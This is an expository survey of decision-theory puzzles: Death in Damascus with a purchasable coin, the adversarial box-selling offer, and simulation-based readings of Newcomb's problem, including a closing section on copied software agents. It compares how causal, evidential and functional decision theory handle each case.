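In Huttegger's model, deliberation gradually removes the correlation between act and prediction, and an EDT agent ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Khan tested whether the model also reconciles EDT with CDT in Death in Damascus, with a payoff of 10 for survival and a deduction of 1 for fleeing.

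Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, and y the probability that he is there if the agent flees. An EDT agent values the acts as follows:

stay: 10x

flee: 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

It therefore prefers to stay when x + y is above 0.9. If Death is right 99% of the time about both acts, x is 0.01, y is 0.99 and their sum is 1, so the agent leans towards staying. As it deliberates, x and y move towards each other. Khan thinks it most plausible that they move by the same amount, in which case their sum stays at 1 and the agent becomes certain that it will stay, though it ends up thinking that Death is equally likely to be in either city.

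If Death were worse at foreseeing departures, with x at 0.01 and y at 0.85, the sum would be 0.86 and the agent would instead become certain that it will flee. A CDT agent would end up undecided in both cases. The two theories agree only if x and y move unequally and the agent's probability of fleeing has exactly the right value when they meet. Khan considers this agreement forced. Newcomb's problem is easier because EDT's choice there depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which always shrinks during deliberation, whereas here it depends on their sum.

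Khan says the causal equilibrium is to flee with probability 0.474. With these payoffs and 99% accuracy, the probability should be about 0.449, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

### A coin for sale

Arif Ahmed added a third option in a 2014 article, *Dicing with Death*. For a small fee d, a merchant will toss a fair coin and send the agent to Aleppo on heads or Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether the agent will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land.

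An EDT agent would pay any fee d below 5, half the value of its life, to toss the coin. Choosing a city directly is worth about 0 because Death will almost certainly be there, while tossing the coin is worth 5 − d. An FDT agent would pay the same fees, because Death can only guess the city if the agent's rule is to toss the coin.

A CDT agent refuses. Let q be its probability that Death is in Damascus. The options are then worth:

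stay: 10(1 − q)

go: 10q

toss the coin: 5 − d

The values of staying and going always average 5, so at least one is 5 or more, and the coin is never the best option. An agent with even credences thinks the coin gives it the same chance of survival as either city but costs more.

Causal decision theorists cannot defend this refusal with the simple argument they use for two-boxing. Taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, but each city is better than the coin only if Death is in the other one. The agent refuses the coin because of its beliefs about where Death is, and those beliefs depend on what it expects to do.

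The coin is tossed after the prediction and before the act, like the die in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent who knew how that die was weighted would want to ignore the roll and take both boxes. The agent in Death in Damascus has no such reason to ignore the coin. Once the agent has committed to the toss, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so the agent might as well follow the result.

### What else Death can foresee

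A CDT agent that ends deliberation evenly undecided still has to go somewhere, so something other than its reasons must break the tie, and to the agent this looks like chance. Harper wrote that such an agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Ahmed's argument requires Death to foresee how this tie will break but not how the merchant's coin will land. Schwarz works through all four combinations in a blog post also called *Dicing with death* (2017).

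| What Death can foresee | CDT: choice and average payoff | EDT: choice and average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | Stay undecided: 5 | Toss the coin: 5 − d |
| The coin only | Stay undecided: 5 | Go to either city: 0 |
| The tie-break only | Stay undecided, apparently: 0 | Toss the coin: 5 − d |
| Both | Stay undecided, apparently: 0 | Go to either city: 0 |

CDT does better in the first two scenarios, EDT does better in the third, and they do equally badly in the fourth. Schwarz therefore counts the first two as counterexamples to EDT rather than to CDT. But his scores for EDT depend on the assumption that an EDT agent cannot deliberately leave its choice to an unpredictable tie-break. If it could, it would value doing so at 5 and match CDT in the first two scenarios.

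The third scenario is Ahmed's, and Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision there. In Skyrms's model, an undecided agent compares the value of each option with the value of being undecided, and moves towards any option that is better. Usually the value of being undecided is the average of the options' values. But if Death can foresee how the tie will break, an undecided agent is sure to die, so being undecided is worth 0. Going straight to Aleppo still looks worth 5, because the agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city.

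| The agent's state | Value of that state | A better option, by CDT's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to stay in Damascus | 0 | Aleppo: 10 |
| Certain to go to Aleppo | 0 | Damascus: 10 |
| Evenly undecided between the cities | 0 | Either city: 5 |
| Certain to toss the coin | 5 − d | Either city: 5 |

Whatever state the agent is in, CDT favours something else, so it may endorse no option at all. Schwarz, who defends CDT, calls this "a little awkward" but finds some appeal in it. Suppose the agent would lose both arms if it tossed the coin. An agent fairly sure it would toss the coin could see that going straight to Aleppo would give it the same chance of survival and spare its arms. Schwarz suggests that people may favour the coin only because they assume that one of the three options must be rational, and the other two clearly are not.

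Decision theory might not settle such a case, or it might need another rule for choosing among unstable states. Schwarz notes that an agent that picks the state with the highest value will toss the coin. This would save its life half the time. But the values in the middle column for the three definite choices are the ones EDT assigns, so a causal decision theorist who adopted this rule would rely on EDT's comparison whenever CDT had no stable answer.

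### Can Death foresee one and not the other?

Lu defends CDT by questioning whether the third scenario makes sense. An agent that can turn itself into a chance device for free, or toss its own penny, has no reason to pay the merchant. Ahmed has to rule out both options, and Lu thinks he should explain how Death could foresee the agent's tie-break but not the coin.

Death might, for instance, fit statistical models to the agent's past behaviour. Lu replies that meeting Death changes the agent's situation completely, much as a shift in the market can ruin a financial model that fitted past data perfectly. Death has no earlier meetings with the agent to study, because the agent would probably not have survived them. This reply is less convincing if Death can study other people. He could record where everyone else went after meeting him, just as Neal's predictor in Newcomb's problem uses statistics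 about other participants.

Death might instead simulate the agent's reasoning. Lu says the simulation would take Death only as far as the equilibrium, where the agent is evenly divided and its final choice looks random. But a choice that looks random to the agent need not be random. If the agent always breaks ties by picking the city that comes first in the alphabet, it will go to Aleppo, and a complete simulation would predict that.

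Lu also argues that people favour the coin because they confuse two situations, and illustrates them with penalty kicks. A goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by reading the kicker's face and muscles. Your coach gives you a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick at the last instant but leaves a small scar on your hand. If the goalkeeper watches you until you kick, you should use the gadget because it stops him from reading you, and CDT recommends it too. In the second situation, he makes his forecast the moment you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar you without helping you score, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper.

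The comparison shows that what matters to a CDT agent is whether the randomising comes before or after the forecast. It may not persuade anyone who favours the coin, because if the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of ordinary kicks, players who use the gadget will score about half the time and the others about once in a hundred. Lu finds it hard to believe in such a goalkeeper, but accepts that CDT agents will do badly against Death if the set-up is possible and they cannot randomise for free. Lu blames the situation for being designed to punish them.

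### The coin as an argument for FDT

Levinstein and Soares accept Ahmed's set-up and use it against CDT. In their version, life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, so a CDT agent values the coin at $499 and at least one city at $500 or more. They doubt that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse the coin if they met Death. They argue that CDT ignores a real dependence, since Death would have been in Aleppo if the agent had chosen Aleppo without the coin.

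Under FDT, this dependence holds even if Death doesn't run a copy of the agent and only looks up in his book where the agent will be or whether it will randomise. Levinstein and Soares say that if the agent thinks the book is reliable, it should treat the entry as depending on its decision procedure. They also distinguish a truly random coin from a mental one, which doesn't help against Death because its results look patternless to the agent but not to him.

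EDT also recommends the coin, so the case does not by itself favour FDT. Levinstein and Soares separate the two theories with a blackmail case. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter. He sends it only if she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay.

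Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites. EDT therefore recommends paying, since she can expect to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't change whether she has termites. Under FDT, her decision rule affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites, whereas Death's location does depend on her rule. Levinstein and Soares therefore argue that EDT recommends the coin for the wrong reason.

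They also describe a version with a third destination. The agent can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, and if it dies there it can talk to the gods, which it values at $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

With a perfect predictor, climbing leads to $500 and the other choices to nothing, so EDT and FDT recommend climbing. CDT cannot recommend it, because Damascus is better than Olympus no matter where Death is. Levinstein and Soares consider this a more general objection to CDT than the one involving the coin, since it does not depend on how the agent deliberates. But the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, and anyone who takes both boxes because of dominance already has a reason not to climb.

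### The adversarial offer

Causal decision theorists can say that Death leaves them without a good option, just as they say the predictor in Newcomb's problem never gave them a chance at the million. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a problem in which the agent can always walk away without losing anything.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. For now, the buyer has no coin or other random device whose outcome the seller cannot foresee.

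The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so the buyer's expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT and FDT agents both decline to buy.

A CDT agent uses its probabilities for what the seller has already done. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted the purchase of box 1 and box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Then

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

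P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. The agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, and therefore buys it.

In an online discussion, *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, a reader suggested that a CDT agent could foresee the loss and decline. Oesterheld answered that an EDT agent calculates the expected content of $0.75 by conditioning on the purchase. A CDT agent uses the unconditional estimate, which is at least $1.50 for one of the boxes. After paying, the CDT agent will agree with the seller that its box is probably empty, because the purchase is now part of its evidence.

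The seller does not have to be very skilled. If she is right 55% of the time about which box a CDT agent will take, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in the box she expects it to leave. The agent then expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying one of the boxes, but it loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are often this predictable. By October 2020, a rock-paper-scissors program that predicts its opponents' moves had played about 2.2 million rounds online and won 61% more often than it lost.

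They also found a way to turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. A CDT agent who expects to buy a box on Tuesday foresees an average loss of $0.25, so it pays. It loses $0.20 for certain, though it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

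In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists would commit to one box before the prediction but not after it, because only the earlier commitment can influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that this explanation does not apply here, since Monday and Tuesday both come after the prediction. The agent's view changes only because on Monday it treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to forecast, and on Tuesday as its own choice.

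A CDT agent could avoid the certain loss by following on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday. Buying nothing is better than paying $0.20, so it would refuse both offers. But this does not help with the original offer, where the agent chooses only once.

### Giving the buyer a coin

The expected loss depends on the seller's ability to predict which box the buyer will take. Suppose the buyer instead chooses between the boxes by tossing a fair coin, and the seller cannot foresee the result. At least one box contains $3, so the buyer has at least an even chance of getting it. The expected loss of $0.25 becomes an expected profit of at least $0.50. EDT and FDT then recommend the coin too.

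Some versions of CDT require the agent to use the coin. An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks best by CDT's standards once the agent knows it will choose that option. Buying box 1 is not ratifiable, because an agent who knew it would buy box 1 would prefer box 2. Buying nothing is not ratifiable either, because both boxes would then probably be full. With an unpredictable coin, taking each box with probability one half is the only ratifiable option.

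Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, gets a similar result without a physical coin. He thinks an act should maximise expected utility given the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice, so he rejects Oesterheld and Conitzer's claim that CDT recommends buying a particular box. On his view, the agent should stay undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how the agent will break the tie, the agent makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT agent who declines, and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

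Schwarz says that if she can foresee the tie-break, CDT has no stable answer, as in the third scenario with Death. He thinks not buying is intuitively better than buying, but he could understand someone saying that no option is permissible and none is forbidden. An agent who expected to buy a box anyway could then reasonably pay $0.20 to prevent the purchase.

### May the seller rule the coin out?

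A causal decision theorist could object that the adversarial offer works only because its rules stop the buyer from tossing a coin, a precaution available to most people. Neal made a similar complaint about Nozick's rule against randomising. But agents in Newcomb's problem have little to gain from a coin, so that rule hardly affects the dispute, whereas in the adversarial offer, being able to toss one determines whether the buyer makes or loses money.

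Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that some agents cannot randomise. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. A defender of CDT would have to say that no such program can follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory and want a decision theory that also advises predictable agents.

Ordinary CDT never strictly prefers the coin. The agent is willing to toss it only if the two boxes look equally good, and even then it may break the tie another way, such as alphabetically. If box 1 always contained an extra cent, an agent who otherwise thought the boxes equally good would no longer be indifferent. A fee causes the same problem as in Ahmed's case. If the coin cost $0.10, using it would still earn the buyer about $0.40 on average. But a CDT agent values at least one box at $0.50 or more, so it refuses the coin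 and loses an average of $0.25.

The seller can also penalise buyers who randomise. She may be able to predict that a buyer will toss a coin, even if she cannot predict how it will land, and leave both boxes empty when she expects a toss. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes this penalty in its version of the offer.

| What the buyer does | What the seller does | Buyer's average result |
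|---|---|---|
| Picks a box without a coin | Predicts with accuracy 0.75 | −$0.25 |
| Tosses a coin between the boxes | Guesses one box and fills the other | $0.50 |
| Tosses a coin between the boxes | Foresees the toss and leaves both empty | −$1.00 |
| Buys nothing | Anything | $0 |

Under this penalty, no option is ratifiable, not even tossing the coin, because a buyer who knew it would toss the coin would expect empty boxes and prefer not to buy. But the penalty also weakens the seller's scheme. A CDT agent who thinks the seller probably expects a toss will believe both boxes are probably empty and keep its money.

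Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that the seller watch the buyer and empty the boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing a coin would then cause the buyer to lose money, so a CDT agent would choose a box directly instead. This restores the original problem, although the seller now needs access to the boxes while the buyer is choosing. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, she has an obvious motive to arrange this, because she profits from predictable buyers. A defender of CDT may still find the arrangement contrived.

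Buyers can usually toss coins, which is a good reason to think that such schemes would often fail in practice. This objection is a weaker defence of CDT itself, because a buyer without a coin can still avoid the loss by declining. Schwarz's version of CDT recommends neither buying a box nor declining in that situation.

Solomon considers whether risk aversion could make a CDT agent choose a safe option. He discusses Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater, a similar problem in which the agent can take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, the other contains $100 and that one is empty. If the predictor expected the agent to take the envelope, each box contains $50. Ordinary CDT never recommends the envelope, because at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more. An agent who gives extra weight to bad outcomes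 can prefer the envelope. With one of Solomon's weightings, an agent who is 50% sure that the predictor expected the envelope, and 25% sure of each box, values each box at $31.25, which is less than the $40 in the envelope.

Solomon accepts that caution does not explain Ahmed's case. An undecided agent already thinks it has an even chance of survival in either city. The coin would give it the same odds for a fee, so caution gives it no reason to pay.

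Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a different change that would help in both problems. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which box 1 is probably empty and a set on which box 2 is. It would then judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Each box looks like a loss on one of these sets, so the buyer declines. The same agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 on every set. It would also pay for Ahmed's coin, which is worth 5 − d wherever Death is, while each city is worth almost nothing if Death is probably there. The drawback is that the agent may refuse both of two complementary bets, one of which must win. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of them.

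## A predictor that simulates the chooser

Lewis imagined a predictor that watches a replica of the chooser, but he did not consider the replica's point of view. A good enough replica has the original's memories, has heard the same explanation of the rules and believes it is standing in front of two boxes. A chooser who knows that the predictor works this way therefore cannot tell whether she is the original or the replica.

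If the chooser is the simulated copy, the predictor has not yet filled the opaque box and is waiting to see what she does, so her choice determines the contents by ordinary causation. The causal graph contains two acts, the copy's and the original's, and the chooser does not know which is hers. One arrow runs from the copy's act to the prediction, which determines the contents of the box, and another runs from the original's act to the payoff. No arrow runs backwards in time, and the graph doesn't need a node for a decision rule or an abstract computation.

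At least two people reached this idea independently. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says he wrote a paper about it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson thought of it around 2002 and published it in his 2005 blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*.

Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor must contain a copy of the chooser, because people can base their choice on anything they like. He imagines a man who, annoyed with the predictor, remembers a summer-camp counsellor who once caught him hiding candy bars. The man counts the letters in the names of the camp, the counsellor and the candy, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Anyone who could predict this would have to know him well enough to predict almost everything else about him. Aaronson therefore calls the task "you-complete",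 by analogy with the hardest problems in a computational class, whose solution would also solve all the others.

Some of Aaronson's readers thought this went too far, because a predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. One reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether people knew and accepted it. It could then skip the simulation, and taking both boxes would be better again. Neal's claim in his 2026 paper is more limited. He thinks simulation is needed only for very high accuracy, say 0.9999, because some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks.

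The argument that a friend who knows what is in the boxes would recommend taking both is also weaker if the chooser is unsure whether they are the simulation. Neal (2006) points out that the simulation may not include the friend. A friend who was there and understood the situation would recommend taking only one box.

### What one box is worth to someone who may be either copy

In his 2026 paper, Neal calculates what CDT and EDT recommend when the predictor runs one simulation. He assumes that the chooser wants the original to end up with as much money as possible, whichever copy she is. The original's payoff depends on which copy is choosing and on what the other copy does:

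| The chooser is | The other copy takes | Payoff if she takes one box | Payoff if she takes both | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| The original | Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| The simulation | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The simulation | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates for the original, and taking one dominates for the simulation, so neither act dominates for someone who could be either. If the odds are even, a CDT agent values one box more highly by

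½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The predictor's accuracy R does not appear in this sum because the advantage of taking one box depends only on which copy is choosing, not on what the other copy does.

An EDT agent does use R, as the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. If the copies choose differently, the original gets either $1,001,000 or nothing, which averages $500,500. The expected values are

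one box: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

The difference is R × $999,000. With R = 0.9, one box is worth $950,050 and both boxes $50,950, a lead of $899,100.

Both theories now recommend one box, but their figures differ because a CDT agent counts only what its own choice causes, while an EDT agent also treats its choice as evidence about the other copy's choice. If the other copy takes one box instead of both, that is worth another $499,500 on average. Choosing one box instead of both raises the probability that the other copy takes one box from 1 − R to R, which adds (2R − 1) × $499,500 to EDT's figure. The two figures are equal when R is one half, because the choice then provides no evidence about the other copy, and EDT's figure is nearly twice CDT's when R is close to 1. CDT's figure still accounts for the full benefit because it applies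 to each of the two choosers. If both take one box instead of two, the original gains 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

An FDT agent also takes one box, but it does not need to wonder which copy it is, because both copies follow its rule. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out this difference in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. In the simulation argument, the chooser influences either the prediction or the original's act, whereas in FDT and Spohn's theory the chooser influences both.

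Neal uses his result to defend CDT. One-boxing seems most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, and EDT's supporters count that intuition as support for their theory. If a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the chooser, CDT would also recommend one-boxing in those cases, so the intuition would not favour either theory. Neal thinks people should take both boxes when the predictor is less accurate and relies on statistics.

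### Dropping the assumptions

CDT recommends one box here only on certain assumptions about the simulation.

| Situation | CDT | EDT (accurate predictor) |
|---|---|---|
| All of Neal's assumptions hold | One box | One box |
| The simulation is not conscious | Both boxes | One box |
| The simulation does not care about the original's money | Both boxes | One box |
| The chance of being the simulation is s instead of ½ | One box if s is above about 0.001 | One box |

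Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything organised so that it thinks like a person is conscious. If this is wrong and the simulation has no experiences, a chooser who is aware of her own experiences knows that she is the original. She then knows that her choice comes after the prediction, so if she follows CDT she takes both boxes. The unconscious simulation would presumably reason the same way and also "take" both, so the original would find the opaque box empty.

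The simulation must also care what happens to the original, because the predictor will probably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses. If it cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to it. The chooser should then decide as if she were the original, which brings back the usual disagreement between CDT and EDT. Neal thinks this indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the original and can never be sure that it isn't the original. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future.

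CDT can recommend taking one box even if the simulation cares very little about the original's money. If the simulation values that money at a fraction w of what the original would, the expected value of taking one box exceeds that of taking both by ½ × (w × $1,000,000 − $1,000), which is positive when w is above 0.001. But Newcomb's problem usually concerns an agent who wants money for itself, and Neal's conditions exclude any wish to affect what another participant receives. The argument therefore works only if the simulation counts the original's money as its own. Aaronson stipulated this when a reader raised the question, saying that the simulated chooser's goal is to maximise what the real one earns. The problem does not arise for a chooser who plans to give the money to charity, since both copies want the charity to have it.

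If the chooser has a chance s of being the simulation, one-boxing beats two-boxing under CDT by s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 is just enough. The simulation has to include the room as well as the person, because otherwise the chooser could tell that they were not simulated and s would be zero. Aaronson notes that pinching oneself would not reveal which one the chooser is, because the simulated chooser feels the pinch too.

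### Half or a third

The odds are harder to assign if the predictor does not always run a simulation. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. The prediction is right 75% of the time. Before the toss, the expected payoff is $750,000 for a rule of taking one box and $251,000 for a rule of taking both.

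The example resembles the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. *Halfers* say that when she wakes, she should still give heads a probability of ½, because she knew she would wake at least once. *Thirders* say ⅓, because over many trials only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Neal (2006) argues for ⅓.

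A halfer facing the boxes gives tails a probability of ½ and, if the coin landed tails, gives herself an even chance of being the simulation, so her overall chance of being the simulation is ¼. A thirder gives ⅓ to each of the three possible positions: the original after heads, the original after tails and the simulation after tails. Under CDT, taking one box is worth $249,250 more than taking both for the halfer and about $332,667 more for the thirder, so each takes only one box.

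Thirders and halfers can disagree if simulations are rare. Suppose the predictor simulates only 15 in every 10,000 choosers and fills the opaque box at random for the rest. A rule of taking one box gains $1,500 on average through the simulations and gives up the $1,000 in the transparent box, so it is better by $500 than a rule of taking both. A thirder calculates that taking one box is better by about $499 and does so. A halfer assigns about half as much probability to being the simulation, calculates that taking one box is worse by about $249, and takes both. A CDT agent therefore follows the rule that was best in advance only if it has the right beliefs about which copy it might be.

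### Three simulations and a die

No simulation of a person could be perfect, because quantum physics rules out copying the complete state of a physical system without disturbing it. Neal expects that some people would often choose differently from their simulations. A predictor might therefore run several simulations and predict the majority choice. Neal works through a case with three simulations in which the copies differ only because each deliberately randomises, taking one box with the same probability p.

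The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the original's average payoff is

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

The average payoff is highest when p is about 0.99983. It is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box would give. At this p, the original takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which adds 17 cents to the average. The box is empty only when two simulations take both boxes in the same trial, which happens about once in 12 million times and lowers the average by about 8 cents. If the predictor ran only one simulation, the average payoff would be the same as under Aaronson's rule for filling the box, so randomising would only lose money.

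Neal then asks whether a chooser would want to use this p herself. She has a ¼ chance of being the original, in which case taking one box costs her $1,000. She has a ¾ chance of being one of the simulations, but then her choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The lead for one box is therefore

−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This is zero at the same value of p, about 0.99983, so she has no reason to regret the choice the die gives her. She would prefer both boxes if p were slightly higher and one box if it were slightly lower. EDT and CDT give the same figure because, once she knows p, she learns nothing from her own roll about how the others will choose. In the earlier version, where the predictor knew p but did not simulate anyone, a chooser who knew her own p wanted both boxes whatever she rolled. The difference here is that her roll may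 be one of those that determine the prediction.

Neal uses the eight cents to refute the idea that all the copies are one person who must make a single choice. If they were, the original could leave only with $1,000,000 or $1,000, and randomising with p = 0.99983 would lose about $167 on average. The eight cents come from trials in which the original takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one. This is a good argument that the copies don't share an act, but they can still share a decision rule. An FDT agent evaluates the rule that sets p, so it also arrives at 0.99983.

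The formula is less favourable to CDT when every copy is certain to make the same choice. The two other simulations then never disagree, so no single simulation can change the prediction, and taking one box looks worse by $250. A CDT agent therefore wants to switch if the shared choice is one box. An agent who expects all its copies to take both boxes has no reason to switch, so it takes both too, and the original leaves with $1,000.

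### When CDT can endorse the best rule

Neal's last formula, multiplied by four (the number of choosers), gives the rate at which the average payoff changes as p rises, so the formula is zero exactly where the average payoff is highest. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this in 1997. Their result applies when all the dependence in a problem comes from exact copies and the agent, like a thirder, gives each possible position a probability proportional to the number of copies expected there. The rule that is best in advance is then always ratifiable, so a CDT agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate.

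Cooper and colleagues ask whether this can also work without exact copies. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora reasons much like her sister but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

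1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The algebra works out as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then with probability 5/6 did what the majority did and with probability 1/6 did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if she had a 6/7 chance of being one of these simulations and a 1/7 chance of being herself.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Average payoff | Ratifiable? |
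|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best rule, cooperating with probability 0.88, is ratifiable, but so is cooperating with probability 0.36, which has the lowest average payoff of all. CDT therefore permits the best rule, but the result doesn't show that a CDT agent will find it.

Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs exist whenever the behaviour of everything that depends on the agent's rule changes smoothly (differentiably) as the rule changes. They replace the count of copies with a weight that reflects how strongly each part of the environment responds to small changes in the rule. The method can fail if the dependence has sudden jumps. They construct a problem with a single best rule that CDT cannot endorse under any reasonable beliefs about the agent's position, meaning beliefs that give some probability to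 being each exact copy that might exist and none to situations that never arise. The predictor who fills the box only when p is above one half produces such a jump.

Here, "the best rule in advance" means the rule that EDT would choose by conditioning on the rule. A CDT agent might not commit to this rule even if it could. For example, if the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA, no commitment made after birth could affect the prediction, so a CDT agent would commit to taking both boxes.

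The beliefs are also harder to accept when nobody is running a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act exactly as it does, even a mere prediction in the predictor's mind. This is plausible for a detailed simulation, but few people would think they might be an entry in a table of statistics. The weights are not unique either, and Cooper and colleagues choose them to make the best rule ratifiable. A causal decision theorist with no other reason to hold these beliefs could fairly object that holding them assumes what EDT was supposed to prove.

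### Copies that share their random numbers

In Neal's case with three simulations, each copy's die must land independently of the others. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with a variant of the adversarial offer. In the original offer, a seller profits by predicting which of two boxes, priced at $1 each, a buyer will choose. In the variant, the seller simulates the buyer once. If the simulation takes a box, the seller puts $3 in the other one. If it takes neither, the seller puts $3 in a box chosen at random.

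| | Best rule in advance | Average result | Can CDT endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copies randomise independently | Choose a box at random | $0.50 | Yes |
| The copies always get the same random result | Buy nothing | $0 | No |

If the simulation and the original get independent random results, choosing at random works as an unpredictable coin does in the original offer and is the only ratifiable rule for a thirder. If both copies always get the same result, the original always picks the box that its simulation picked, finds it empty and loses $1. It should then buy nothing, as EDT and FDT recommend.

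A CDT agent cannot settle on buying nothing. Suppose it expects both copies to decline. If it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the original won't buy a box anyway. If it is the original, the seller has put $3 in one of the boxes at random, so buying either box is worth 50 cents on average. The agent therefore prefers to buy, as long as it gives any probability to being the original.

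A CDT agent that expects to buy a box still won't decline. If it thinks both copies are more likely to take box 1, it prefers box 2 whether it is the original or the simulation. The original expects the money to be in box 2, while the simulation can take box 2 so that the seller puts the money in box 1, where the original will probably look. If the agent thinks both boxes are equally likely to be taken, the original still prefers buying either one to declining. In Newcomb's problem, uncertainty about whether it is the simulation leads a CDT agent to the same choice as EDT and FDT, but here no such uncertainty can make it decline.

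### Software agents

A predictor could copy a computer program exactly, because digital computers are designed to let their states be duplicated. If the program also deliberates in an artificial environment, with no camera or other outside input, the predictor can run the duplicate on a faster computer and learn the choice before the original makes it. Neal accepts that this prediction would be perfect, but he thinks a good enough simulation of a human chooser is almost certainly unattainable.

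An exact copy of a program normally includes the starting value of its random number generator, so the copy and the original get the same "random" results. Running three simulations then gives the predictor no more information than running one, and the eight cents disappear. The seller in the adversarial offer can likewise make the copies' choices match. To prevent this, the original would need a source of randomness that the predictor had not copied, such as a physical device attached to its computer. Cooper and colleagues also mention that a predictor with the source code might calculate the program's probabilities directly instead of sampling its choices. In that case there might be no simulated chooser that the program could turn out to be.

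Neal nevertheless treats Newcomb's problem for software as different from the standard problem, which is about what humans should do, and he does not think the answer for an AI has to be the same. He is unsure whether two computers running the same program in identical environments would produce two conscious beings or one. If the answer is two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also produces two. If the answer is one, he asks whether a barely visible difference in colour between the environments would make it two.

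CDT recommends taking one box whether there is one being or two, but the number changes its calculation. With two beings and even odds of being either, taking one box leads by $499,500. With only one being, a single choice determines both what is in the box and what the original takes, so CDT compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and taking one box leads by $999,000. A puzzle from Constructor Theory, in which an automaton chooses between boxes of puppies, also depends on the fact that the predictor's earlier simulation of the automaton determined the contents.

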